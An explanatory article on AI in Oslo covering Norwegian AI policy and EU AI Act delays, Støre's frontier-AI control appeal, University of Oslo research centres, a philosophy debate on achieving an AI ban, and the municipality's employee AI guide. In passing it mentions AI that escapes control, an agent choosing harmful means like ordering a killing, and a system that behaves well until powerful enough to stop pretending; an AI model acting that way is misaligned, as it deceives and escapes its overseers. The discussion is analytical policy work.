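# AI research, municipal AI rules and PauseAI protests in Oslo

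## National AI policy made in Oslo

Oslo is Norway's capital and largest city. The national parliament, the Storting, meets in the city centre, and the prime minister and the ministries have their offices nearby. Ministers make national policy on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers at the University of Oslo, the country's oldest university, study AI, and the municipality writes AI rules for its own employees and schools. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, has announced protests in the city.

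Norway has three levels of government: the state, the counties and the municipalities. Municipalities run primary and lower secondary schools, and counties run upper secondary schools. Oslo is both a municipality and a county, so one authority runs its public schools from first grade to the end of upper secondary. An elected city council governs Oslo, and an executive, the city government (byråd), answers to the council. The national government and the Storting, not the city, make national AI policy, though both are also based in Oslo.

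EU rules also limit what AI law the Norwegian state can write. Norway is outside the European Union but participates in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, and in return it adopts the EU's rules for that market. Norwegian ministers have no vote when the EU passes these rules. A joint committee of the EU and the EEA countries then adds each rule to the agreement, and the Storting passes any national law the rule requires. The EU therefore writes most of the content of Norway's AI law, while the national authorities in Oslo mainly decide on timing and supervision.

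### From the 2020 strategy to the 80% target

The government published a national AI strategy in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. The strategy defined AI systems as ones that act, physically or digitally, by interpreting and processing data to reach a given goal. Under this definition, some AI systems can also adapt by analysing how their earlier actions affected their surroundings. The definition is broad because it doesn't require learning, so a program that follows rules a person wrote could count as AI.

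Two members of the Storting, Fylkesnes and Hussein, later quoted that definition in *Representantforslag 232 S*, a motion of 9 May 2023 on "democratic artificial intelligence", in an attempt to slow the technology down. They proposed that the public sector stop adopting new commercial AI tools until there were rules for each area of use. They also proposed requiring companies to have a licence to collect, use and store public and personal data, with conditions on purpose, storage and sharing. Finally, they asked the government to give the Storting a white paper on its AI work in every sector.

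Fylkesnes and Hussein based the licensing idea on an analogy with natural resources. Norway has long made companies apply for permission to exploit common resources, and they argued that data is the central resource in AI. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that its AI is ethical, robust and reliable before selling it. They contrasted this precautionary approach with the risk-based one that the EU and the G7 group of rich democracies were taking. They also cited a survey, which they did not name, in which more than half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction above 10%.

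Government policy went in the opposite direction from the Storting motion. On 4 September 2024, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre spoke at the University of Oslo, at a seminar with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, Støre (2024) said the government was speeding up the use of AI in public services and aimed for 80% of the public sector to have adopted it by the end of 2025.

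Støre did not say whether he meant 80% of agencies, employees or services, or how much use counted as adoption. If one chatbot on an agency's website is enough, 80% is a low bar, and under the 2020 definition even older rule-based software might count. It is therefore unclear whether the public sector met the target, or what meeting it would have shown.

In the more worried half of the same speech, Støre quoted Russell's question about how people can keep power over entities more powerful than themselves, and called it "quite terrifying". He said that regulation needed international cooperation, that Norway would introduce the EU's legislation in parallel with the EU, and that even a small country should tell the larger powers to work together. He planned to say so in China, where he was flying that Sunday. His promises on the EU's law and on the great powers both came up again two years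 later.

### The EU AI Act, still not Norwegian law

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is bringing it into force in steps until August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for testing, documentation and oversight where AI could do serious harm, for example in health care, education and recruitment. For chatbots and similar systems, it requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI. It sets no requirements for low-risk tools such as spelling checkers.

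Norway planned to have its own version of the EU's AI Act in force from late summer 2026, as Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, announced in the Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*. The ministry sent out a draft in the summer of 2025. By August 2026 Tung had a new timetable, which she gave to the news agency NTB in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). She planned a consultation that autumn on the EU's latest changes and hoped to put a bill to the Storting in spring 2027. This depended on negotiations with the EU over how to fit the Act into the EEA agreement.

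Part of the difficulty was that Norway could hardly finish its law while the EU was still changing the original. In June 2026 the EU approved a package of simplifications which, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, postponed the duties for a large group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The Norwegian ministry opened its consultation on these changes on 30 October. Teige (2026), in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, reports that the consultation paper attributed the postponement to technical standards, guidance and national supervision all taking longer than expected.

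The EU's delay explains only part of the gap. Since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a machine. Norway has no such requirement, although Norwegian companies must comply if their systems are for use in the EU. Tung responded in Digi.no that the delay does not leave AI unregulated, since data protection law, the penal code and copyright law also cover it. That is fair, but those laws were not written to make companies label chatbots, and at the start of December 2026 Norway still had no AI law in force.

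The government has picked the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), the telecoms regulator, to coordinate supervision. Its head office is in Lillesand, on the south coast, some 250 kilometres from Oslo. Nkom can explain the Act but has no powers under it until the Storting passes the ministries' proposed law. The system also includes KI-Norge ("AI Norway"), a national arena for innovative and responsible use of AI.

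In the meantime, the government has used non-binding measures. The Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) advises public bodies on generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a prompt. According to Digi.no's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale*, Støre and Torgeir Micaelsen, who had succeeded Tung as minister, planned to sign a letter of intent on responsible use of AI at work with employers' organisations and trade unions on 2 October 2026.

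### A report on superintelligence

The AI Act deals mostly with systems that people already use. A joint report from December 2025 by two public bodies in Oslo, the Norwegian Board of Technology and the Norwegian Human Rights Institution, examines what would happen to human rights if superintelligence arrived by 2030. It defines superintelligence as machine intelligence that surpasses human capabilities. The Board advises the Storting and the government on new technology, but neither body can make rules.

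The Norwegian text by the Board (Teknologirådet, 2025), *Superintelligens, makt og menneskerettigheter*, adds to that definition three forms of superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine might do everything a person can, but much faster. It might coordinate many intelligent systems so that together they outperform people. Or it might be no faster than a person but smarter, and so see patterns that people can't. The definition leaves out consciousness, on the grounds that a machine could be superintelligent without having any experiences.

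They are careful about how likely any of this is. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at most tasks by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They also cite the contrasting view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that practical obstacles will slow down. Some of their evidence quickly became dated. They report that models in 2025 could do tasks that take a person about an hour, but by late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They argue that control matters even if superintelligence is not certain to come, because losing control could do severe harm.

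The four scenarios for 2030 differ in who has control: companies, states, global institutions, or nobody in particular. Human rights law binds states, so if companies run superintelligent systems without public oversight, people's rights come to depend in practice on contract terms and the market. A country that relies on foreign systems also loses some of its autonomy. But a state with superintelligence might become too strong for the courts, the press and the voters who are supposed to check it. The Norwegian Board of Technology and its partner do not say which scenario is best. They conclude that a single state probably can't regulate superintelligence, and they call for international cooperation, systems that outsiders can audit, transparency, a spread of power and effective enforcement.

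The key conclusions give a minister little guidance, since they name no ministry, law or deadline. They do offer a small state a reason to put effort into international rules, and Støre took up that argument nine months later.

### Whether to test AI models or build them

In early 2026, the business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv carried a dispute about foreign AI. Tellef Raabe and Aksel Sterri of the Norwegian Computing Center, an Oslo research institute, proposed a national AI safety agency to test and evaluate the large language models that Norway increasingly relies on, including in critical infrastructure.

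The reply came from NorwAI, a research centre at the technical university NTNU in Trondheim. *Norway Shouldn't Just Test AI Models*, by Thaulow and Gulla, agrees about the problem but calls the proposed solution incomplete. They expect the future of AI to lie in models for particular fields, such as medicine, law or energy. NorwAI is working on one with the regional health authority Helse Midt-Norge, using Norwegian clinical texts. They argue that a general safety agency could not judge by itself whether such a model understands a patient record, because that takes clinicians and clinical data. They add that a testing agency will not really understand how models fail if its staff have never trained one.

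The kitchen argument is a good reason to build some Norwegian models, but it does not show that building can replace testing. Thaulow and Gulla expect general models to remain one component among many, so Norwegian agencies and companies will keep using them, and someone will have to find out what they do. When Thaulow and Gulla say that specialised models are safer, they mostly mean that the training data is known and that experts can check the answers against professional standards. Those are points about accuracy. A Norwegian health model has no bearing on whether a foreign general model could help someone attack the power grid. Thaulow and Gulla also lead a centre that would gain from the investment they recommend. That doesn't make them wrong, but their claim that specialised models are "significantly better" in their own fields needs test results, and they give none.

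### Støre's appeal of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre had turned his attention to the most advanced AI models. After Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of development, Støre began telephoning colleagues abroad. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

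The appeal that followed came together in about a week. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), the idea arose at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, that was meant to be about the Arctic. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed to front the appeal and launched it on 21 September to coincide with the leaders' week at the UN General Assembly in New York. The appeal is Norwegian foreign policy, and its connection to Oslo is that the prime minister's office is there.

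The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. It has three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see to it that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
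- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

A stronger version of the last request circulated in Norway. According to the fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), published by the public broadcaster NRK, the institution would summon states that cross the limits, which makes it sound like a court. In the English text, the states meet after AI capabilities cross a threshold.

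Twenty-two leaders had signed at launch. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the others came from 20 countries: Norway, Finland (both president and prime minister), Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The United States and China, where the leading companies are based, stayed out, and Britain and France were not on the first list either.

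The appeal drew criticism within a week. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder and a member of the Board of Technology, told Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, that it has no real power. He said a signature from Støre does not steer what an American company explores or develops, and he thought Europe was once again regulating when it could be innovating. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said the appeal includes no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions, only a promise to want to make rules.

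This describes the text accurately, and the government hardly disputed it. When an NRK interviewer asked what an appeal changes, Micaelsen granted that it was a fair question. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report his defence that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has, since a few companies in a few countries hold the research frontier. Støre was more hopeful. He told Digi.no that there is deep unease about AI in Washington and Beijing too, and that the G7, under French leadership, was working on how to take the matter further. A G7 agreement would include the United States but not China, which isn't a member.

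Støre also pointed to nuclear technology, where states set up the International Atomic Energy Agency and a non-proliferation treaty. The agency opened in 1957, more than a decade before the treaty, which supports his case by showing that an institution can come first and binding rules later. The comparison is weaker in that the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the agency from the beginning. Støre's disagreement with Goodwin is smaller than the headlines suggested. Goodwin objected that the race is happening now, but he allowed that appeals can do some good in the long run, and in October Urke (2026), in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, described him as positive about Norway taking the initiative.

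At home, the appeal did lead to some work. Urke reports that the government had begun on a new strategy for AI and AI safety, and that it would also use the advice from a meeting with specialists to follow up the appeal. On 13 November the ministry appointed a fast-working expert group led by Olav Lysne, a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University. The group is to assess what AI means for the country's basic security interests, according to *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026). The extreme scenarios it is considering range from biological weapons to AI that escapes control altogether, according to *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* (Jørgenrud, 2026). Those are dangers of the large general models that Raabe and Sterri wanted Norway to test. The group's advice is due by 1 March 2027, shortly before the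 ministry hopes to bring its AI bill to the Storting.

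## AI research at the University of Oslo

The University of Oslo takes part in all six national AI research centres that the Research Council of Norway chose in June 2025, and leads two of them. The government set aside at least one billion kroner for AI research over five years. According to the council's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*, it received 50 applications, and each of the six centres can receive up to 200 million kroner. Most of the university's AI research aims to make the technology reliable, lawful and useful. A much smaller part deals with what could happen if AI became far more capable, and includes a 2025 paper on how to bring about a lasting ban on developing such systems.

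### Making AI trustworthy

TRUST, the Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI, runs from 2025 to 2030. The university leads it with the research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian Computing Center. The statistician Arnoldo Frigessi headed the centre when the council announced the award. dScience, the university's centre for computational and data science, hosts TRUST, according to the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI). According to the Norwegian Computing Center's *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI*, TRUST has 77 other partners from research, industry, the public sector and civil society.

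The centre's researchers want AI systems to be more accurate, interpretable, inclusive and fair, but a system can achieve some of these aims and not others. Suppose NAV, the national welfare agency and one of the centre's partners, used AI to assess claims. The system could be right 95% of the time and still wrongly reject one group of applicants far more often than others. It could also be accurate for every group but unable to give the reasons an applicant needs to appeal. Researchers can't decide which failure is worse just by improving the algorithms, so TRUST also employs lawyers, social scientists and philosophers.

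The partners include the tax administration, the courts administration, the police directorate and Digdir, which give the researchers real cases to work on. They also include Nkom, the regulator due to coordinate supervision of the AI Act, and companies that will have to follow the Act, such as the bank DNB and the insurer Gjensidige. Nkom needs the expertise, but it will have to keep some distance from its research partners once it has powers over them.

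TRUST also works on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little human help. *Samarbeider KI-agenter logisk, kan de finne på å bestille en leiemorder* (2026), a forskning.no article by the university's own communications staff, jokingly warns in its title that agents which cooperate logically might order a contract killing. The worry is that an agent may choose a harmful means to a goal because nobody ruled it out. The article describes the aim as agents that people can check down to the smallest detail. That is a very high standard, because a log can show which files an agent opened and which messages it sent, but explaining why a large neural network chose those steps is much harder. One of the centre's leaders is Malcolm Langford, the law professor who criticised Støre's appeal on frontier AI.

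### Building knowledge into a model

Integreat, the Norwegian Centre for Knowledge-driven Machine Learning, is older than TRUST and more mathematical. It is a Centre of Excellence, a status that the Research Council awards about every five years. Glad (2023) reports in *Norwegian centre for knowledge driven machine learning* that about 160 centres applied in that round and nine were chosen, five of them at the University of Oslo. Integreat opened in September 2023 and runs until 2033, with the Norwegian Computing Center and UiT The Arctic University of Norway as partners. According to the University of Oslo, it has 30 researchers, plus guests, PhD students and postdocs, and a grant of €16 million over ten years. At about 11 kroner to the euro, TRUST can receive slightly more than that over five years.

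In a 2023 talk, Ingrid Glad, one of the centre's researchers, listed the faults they hope to fix. Machine learning algorithms are fragile, she said, and most can't produce explanations for their results or estimates of their uncertainty. They also need huge amounts of carefully prepared data and a lot of energy. Integreat's researchers think many of these faults arise because a model usually has to learn everything from data, including things that people already know.

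One way to add knowledge is to change what the model tries to minimise during training. Take a cup of coffee that cools in a room. Physics gives a rule for this: the coffee loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. A model $T_\theta(t)$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, can learn to predict the temperature at time $t$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(T_\theta(t_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(T_\theta'(s_j)+k\,\big(T_\theta(s_j)-T_{\text{room}}\big)\Big)^2$$

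The first sum, as in ordinary machine learning, measures how far the predictions are from the $N$ thermometer readings $y_i$. The second sum measures how badly the predicted curve breaks the cooling rule, where $k$ is the cooling rate. The $M$ times $s_j$ require no measurements, so the researcher can choose as many as needed. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts relative to the readings.

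A model given only five readings from the first ten minutes could predict almost anything for the next hour. Adding the rule makes its prediction level off at room temperature. But if someone opens a window, $T_{\text{room}}$ changes, and a model that still uses the old value will make errors that a purely data-driven model might avoid. The method therefore works best where data is scarce and the knowledge is reliable, as in much of engineering. It is harder to apply to areas such as hiring, where there is no such rule to write down.

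Researchers call this approach physics-informed learning. In *Postdoc Announcements 2025*, Ramezani-Kebrya advertised a project that combines it with data-driven methods and digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a physical system. Knowledge can also be a logical rule that the model may never break, or a statistical assumption about which answers are likely before any data comes in. Integreat plans to bring together the statisticians, logicians and machine learning researchers who specialise in these methods. It has also begun to share staff with TRUST, which co-funded four of eight PhD positions that ILLC's *Open Positions* listed in 2026.

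### Language models and the university's own chat service

The Language Technology Group, in the Department of Informatics, trains open language models for Norwegian. Norwegian text is scarce compared with English and split between two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. The group therefore built NorMistral-11B, which has 11.4 billion parameters, from a general model by the French company Mistral. It first replaced the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into pieces, because a multilingual one cuts Norwegian words into more pieces than necessary, which slows the model. It next adapted the model's internal representations to the new pieces, then trained the whole network further on text that included both written standards and Northern Sámi.

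Building on Mistral's model produces a capable Norwegian model with relatively little compute. But Thaulow and Gulla's point that builders know their training data then holds only in part, because the Oslo group knows what data it added but not everything Mistral had used.

Another project on Ramezani-Kebrya's list, with Andrey Kutuzov as its contact, is about separating a language model's linguistic knowledge from its factual knowledge. A model learns grammar and facts from the same text and stores both in the same parameters. If researchers could separate the two, they could correct an outdated fact without damaging the model's Norwegian. They could also build a small model that is good at the language and looks up facts elsewhere, which would suit languages with little available text.

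The university's IT department launched GPT UiO, a chat service for students and employees, in autumn 2023. It gives users access to OpenAI's GPT models through a separate interface. Research Professional News (2023) reported that the service had 12,000 users by that December.

Under the university's colour code, users may enter green data, which is open, and yellow data, which includes ordinary personal information such as names and phone numbers. They may not enter red data, which is confidential, so a medical researcher can't paste in patient records. *Privacy-protected AI chat on its way to UiO*, which University of Oslo staff wrote while developing the service, said that a version for red data could be of great value to research and that they would explore it. The terms of service allow use only for work related to the university or to a customer institution, and rule out "general content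 production".

The privacy protection is partly technical and partly contractual. The university keeps the chat history on its own servers and does not pass on users' names. Research Professional News reported that Microsoft has no access to the questions or answers. But the University of Oslo explains that the model runs on servers in Ireland under a data processing agreement with Microsoft, so each question must be sent there. Microsoft is therefore kept from using the questions mainly by the agreement and European data protection law, which is a good reason to keep red data out.

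### Lawyers and roboticists

Contracts and data protection law also matter for robots, which collect information wherever they work. In the project "Vulnerability in the Robot Society" (VIROS), the university's Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law worked with ROBIN, the robotics and intelligent systems group at the Department of Informatics. The Research Council funded the project, which studied how law and technical design together can protect people who share hospitals, homes and other places with robots.

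Robot design and privacy law are hard to separate in practice, because an engineer's choice of sensor largely determines how much personal data needs legal protection. A robot that watches for falls in an old person's home could use a camera or a sensor that records only distances. The camera may detect more, but it also records the person undressing. Once the robot is finished, a lawyer can do little except forbid it or ask for consent.

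The project's lawyers also studied topics well beyond robots. The University of Oslo's programme for a 2024 conference lists talks on copyright in AI output, the drafting of the EU AI Act and who should pay when AI causes harm. Two talks covered liability, one on a proposed EU directive and the other on Norwegian law. The directive would have made it easier for victims to show that an AI system caused their loss, which is difficult when nobody can fully explain the system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so more now depends on product liability rules and national law. TRUST has taken up the subject, and the University of Bergen's *Participating in the AI Centre TRUST* describes how the university's tort and insurance law group joined the centre.

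### How much of the research is about extreme risks

TRUST and Integreat list reliability, fairness, transparency and efficiency among their aims. The language, robotics and legal projects are also mainly about systems that exist or soon will. Some of this research would help with much more capable AI, especially TRUST's work on checking what agents do, but preventing a catastrophe is not the main purpose of any of these groups.

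The researchers' own views may help explain this. Glad gathered a group of AI researchers to discuss whether an AI doomsday is likely. According to forskning.no's *Blir KI vår dommedag?* (2026), none of them believed that AI would wipe out humanity, and Glad said she couldn't imagine how it would happen. The researchers were more worried about other things.

Ludvig Lilleby Johansson left a consulting firm over his concern about AI and founded an organisation called Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"). He said that nuclear weapons are hard to hack because they are not connected to the internet, but that AI could persuade people to start wars with each other. He pointed to research showing that AI is very good at persuasion.

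Neither side's case is strong as reported. Changing someone's mind in a conversation is very different from getting a government to launch missiles. But failing to imagine how AI could destroy humanity is also weak evidence that it can't, particularly when the systems might be smarter than the people doing the imagining. Someone can also believe that AI won't destroy humanity and still put the chance at 5%, which would be more than enough to justify research on the problem.

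### A plan for a lasting ban on advanced AI

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), two philosophers at the university, start from the possibility of extinction. They ask how supporters of a ban on advanced AI research could get one that lasts, and focus on where the political force for it could come from. Aksel Sterri also co-wrote the proposal for a national agency to test AI models.

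They start from an article in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who set out four ways humanity might survive AI. Science might hit a barrier, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that don't conflict with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. To bring about a ban, they suggest using accidents as warning shots. They imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody halts development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the safeguard and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents could therefore make a ban less likely. They want safety advocates to put more effort into "accident leveraging", which means being ready to use an accident to build support for a ban.

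Sterri and Skjelbred object on moral and practical grounds. They doubt that it is morally acceptable to raise the risk of serious accidents for a distant goal that might never be reached. They also argue that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and that after a huge one it might be too late. Worst of all, there might be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

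In their December 2025 reply, Cappelen and colleagues answer the moral objection by saying they never proposed causing accidents, only making better use of those that occur. This is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem. When developing the strategy, they also suggested that its supporters may have reason to prefer making companies pay after an accident over requiring licences before release, partly because licences prevent more accidents. Choosing a rule for that reason is uncomfortably close to allowing the harm.

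Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on job losses instead. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will be unemployed while they look for work or retrain, and some will see no point in retraining for a job that AI may take next. Their anger could bring unions, and even small businesses, into a coalition much broader than today's AI safety movement. The argument depends on speed, because if the change is slow, new jobs appear, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for not keeping up.

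Sterri and Skjelbred therefore say that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income. They also warn that mass unemployment could push skilled people towards terrorism, bring authoritarian parties to power or raise the risk of war, any of which could make a global agreement harder to reach.

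Sterri and Skjelbred's moral defence of the plan is the weakest part of their argument. They argue that automation is generally a permissible way to harm workers, largely because almost everyone benefits in the long run. But this automation is meant to provoke a ban that would cut off many of those benefits. The plan also works only if enough people suffer, which isn't true when a company replaces its staff to save money. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that safety advocates will have trouble leading a workers' revolt if they did nothing to prevent the job losses. They suggest that some advocates speed up automation while others build the coalition. They leave open whether that could work without becoming public, and publishing the idea in a journal has probably made secrecy harder.

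Another problem is that AI might become dangerous before it has replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need enormous investments, and that investors will want profitable products along the way. However, Johansson expects that a company with an extremely capable system would use it to automate science or develop weapons instead of selling access. Investors might well pay for that, and the public would see few job losses before the danger arrived.

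Cappelen and colleagues raise three further doubts:

- They know of no good historical example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in a field. The Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England, failed. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that grew partly out of fears for jobs, but a petrol station can't move its work to another country and an AI company can.
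- Unrest in one country does little to change policy in another. If Europe banned AI development, the United States and China could carry on and expect faster growth.
- The more an economy depends on AI, the harder it becomes to remove, so rapid automation might make a ban less likely. They don't know how to weigh this against the extra public support.

The second doubt is the most damaging. Sterri and Skjelbred want a global ban, and they expect labour movements to coordinate across borders if unemployment rises everywhere. A global ban would have to include China, which allows no independent trade unions.

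Even where unions are free, it isn't clear that they would ask for the right thing. Workers who lose their jobs to AI have an obvious interest in compensation or limits on its use, but much less in stopping research on future models. The letter of intent that Støre planned with Norwegian unions and employers, for example, was about AI at work. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that banning only deployment would be dangerous, because research could continue out of sight until someone lifted the ban.

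## Oslo municipality's rules for services and schools

Oslo municipality's AI rules cover everyday matters such as what employees may type into a chatbot and when teachers may let a class use one. The main document is *Veileder for kunstig intelligens*, an eight-page guide for employees. The city government's finance department issued it on 10 October 2023 and revised it on 1 July 2024.

### Three kinds of AI

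The guide borrows its definition of AI from the national strategy of 2020. That definition is broad enough to include the spam filter in an inbox, so the finance department divides AI into three kinds and concentrates on the last:

- AI built into office software, such as synonym suggestions in Word and the background filter in Teams. Employees can leave the legal checks to their employer. The agency that runs the municipality's shared IT systems is responsible for those, and other agencies are responsible for the systems they buy themselves.
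- AI that a municipal agency develops to solve a problem of its own. Developers should build in privacy from the start and work in teams that cover several fields. For most of the details, the guide refers them to Digdir and the national data protection authority.
- Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which employees can start using without telling anyone.

The division between built-in and generative tools was clearer in 2023 than it is now. A chatbot that a supplier puts inside a word processor is both. The guide leaves it unclear whether an employee can trust such a tool with a personnel file because it came with the employer's software, or should keep the file away from it because it is generative AI.

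### Three cautions and thirteen rules

The advice on generative AI starts with three cautions. AI is a machine, even if it feels like a person. It can give information that looks right but is completely wrong. Whatever an employee types into an AI service at work will be used to train the model and will be retained.

Employees must never:

- share personal information about employees or residents
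- share sensitive information, such as details critical to operations
- share login details or passwords
- paste in internal or sensitive documents, or excerpts from them
- trust an AI to be truthful without checking the facts
- use AI alone to make decisions that significantly affect people

They must always:

- read the output critically and look for inaccuracies, bias and misinformation
- consider whether the AI infringes copyright, especially a third party's
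- use the municipality's visual identity and picture style (a rule added in 2024)
- clearly label content they have used generative AI to make, and credit the service
- remember that they are responsible for AI-generated text they send or publish
- be open about using AI-generated text, images, code or other material
- watch for fraud, which AI has made easier, and ask the municipality's data security team if in doubt

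The ban on letting AI alone make important decisions resembles Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike the guide, it has exceptions, for instance where national law permits automation. How much the guide's ban covers depends on what "alone" means. An employee who approves 40 AI recommendations in an hour has formally made 40 decisions, although she can hardly have read the applications.

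The labelling rule is easy to follow for pictures, and the guide's example is a caption for an illustration. The rule is harder to follow for text because it sets no minimum amount of AI use. An employee who asks a chatbot to shorten one sentence might have to label a whole report. Few people will do that, and if they get used to ignoring the rule for minor edits, they may also ignore it when a label would matter.

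Besides its outright ban on using personal data, the guide recommends waiting, because it was uncertain whether the generative AI of the time could comply with data protection law. An agency that wants to go ahead must expect to do considerable legal groundwork, and its management must make the decision. The ban and the advice are consistent if the ban applies to individual employees and only management can make an exception, but the guide doesn't explain them that way.

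### What force the rules have

The guide only proposes rules, although it uses words like "never" and "always". The finance department deliberately left each municipal agency to adopt its own rules, and made the head of the agency responsible for its use of AI and for training its staff. Employees in different agencies may therefore have different rules for the same chatbot. *Policy for bruk av kunstig intelligens* (2024), a template for municipalities from the association for municipal information security, KiNS, is stricter. It applies to all employees and hired staff who use AI on the municipality's behalf, and all use must follow it.

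Some of Oslo's rules restate legal requirements, so they bind employees even in agencies that haven't adopted them. For example, an employee can't send a resident's health information to an outside company without a legal basis. But Norway has no general law on labelling AI-made text, so the labelling rule binds employees only if their agency has adopted it.

The guide also has to cover a gap in the municipality's 2010 ICT regulations. Section 10 makes the agency that owns an IT system responsible for keeping it lawful and useful. This works for a payroll system that an agency has bought, but no agency owns the system when an employee opens a private ChatGPT account. The finance department points out that employees had already come to use Google at work in the same way.

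### Borrowed rules and an outdated claim

The finance department based its rules on Digdir's guidelines for the public sector, the European Commission's rules for its staff and Harvard University's for its students. It doesn't say which rule came from which source, but some are easy to match. In 2023 the Commission told its staff to check whether AI output infringed copyright. In its guidelines from the same year, Harvard made users responsible for what they published and warned that generative AI made scams easier.

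*Veiledning for ansvarlig utvikling og bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor* (Osberg, 2023) presents Digdir's guidance as an unfinished "open beta" that relied on users' comments. It had separate advice on generating text, images and code, some of which needed to be quick to change. Oslo put the parts it borrowed into a fixed document. The July 2024 version still listed Google's chatbot as Bard, although Google had renamed it Gemini in February.

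Oslo's guide warns employees that everything they type will train the model. This was true of ChatGPT when it was new, as Nøsen (2024) notes in *Språkmodeller i undervisning*, because OpenAI at first used all questions and answers for further training. But by the time Oslo issued its guide, OpenAI had stopped training by default on text that business customers sent through its programming interface, and users of the ordinary ChatGPT could switch training off. Text typed into the University of Oslo's GPT UiO, which OsloMet also offers to its students and staff, is not used for training either, because of the university's agreement with Microsoft.

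A provider can train on a text, store it for a while, or only process it to produce an answer, depending on the service, its settings and the contract. Even processing alone can be unlawful if the text contains personal data and the municipality has no agreement with the provider. The ban on sharing personal data is therefore sound, but the guide gives employees a poor reason for it. An employee who learns that the approved chatbot doesn't train on her text might conclude that she can paste in anything.

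### An invented example: a letter refusing a benefit

Suppose a caseworker in one of Oslo's city districts has to refuse a man's application for help with an electricity bill, and she wants to use a chatbot for the letter. The case is invented, but the rules are from the guide.

A municipal employee first has to choose a chatbot. According to the 2024 revision, any chatbot the municipality has officially adopted has its own specific rules. The guide doesn't ban private accounts, but it includes a warning to be very careful with tools that aren't the employer's. The choice therefore depends on what the employee's district has adopted.

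She must make the decision to refuse herself, so she can't paste in the application and let the chatbot decide. But the guide doesn't specify whether she may ask the chatbot for a recommendation, or how much she must check before following it.

Next she writes the prompt, which must not include the man's name, national identity number, income or excerpts from his file. She can ask for a polite letter that refuses help with an electricity bill because the applicant's income is too high, then fill in the details herself. If the man is a retired opera singer with six children, a prompt that mentions this could identify him even without his name, and the guide has no test for when a description becomes personal data.

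The draft may look finished but cite a section that doesn't exist or give the wrong deadline for an appeal. If the deadline is wrong, the man could lose his chance to complain. She has to check both, and she is responsible for the letter once she sends it.

Finally, she has to label the letter and credit the chatbot. The guide doesn't say whether this still applies if she has rewritten every sentence. A label alone could also mislead the man into thinking a machine had turned him down. A better label would be "A caseworker made this decision and used AI to help write the letter", but she would have to think of that wording herself.

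### Tools that handle personal data

By 2026, Oslo municipality was testing AI for record-keeping in child welfare and health services, according to *Tester KI for journalføring i barnevern og helse* (Mehammer, 2026). The municipality chose the supplier Journalia after a procurement process, and the aim is to give employees more time to follow up residents.

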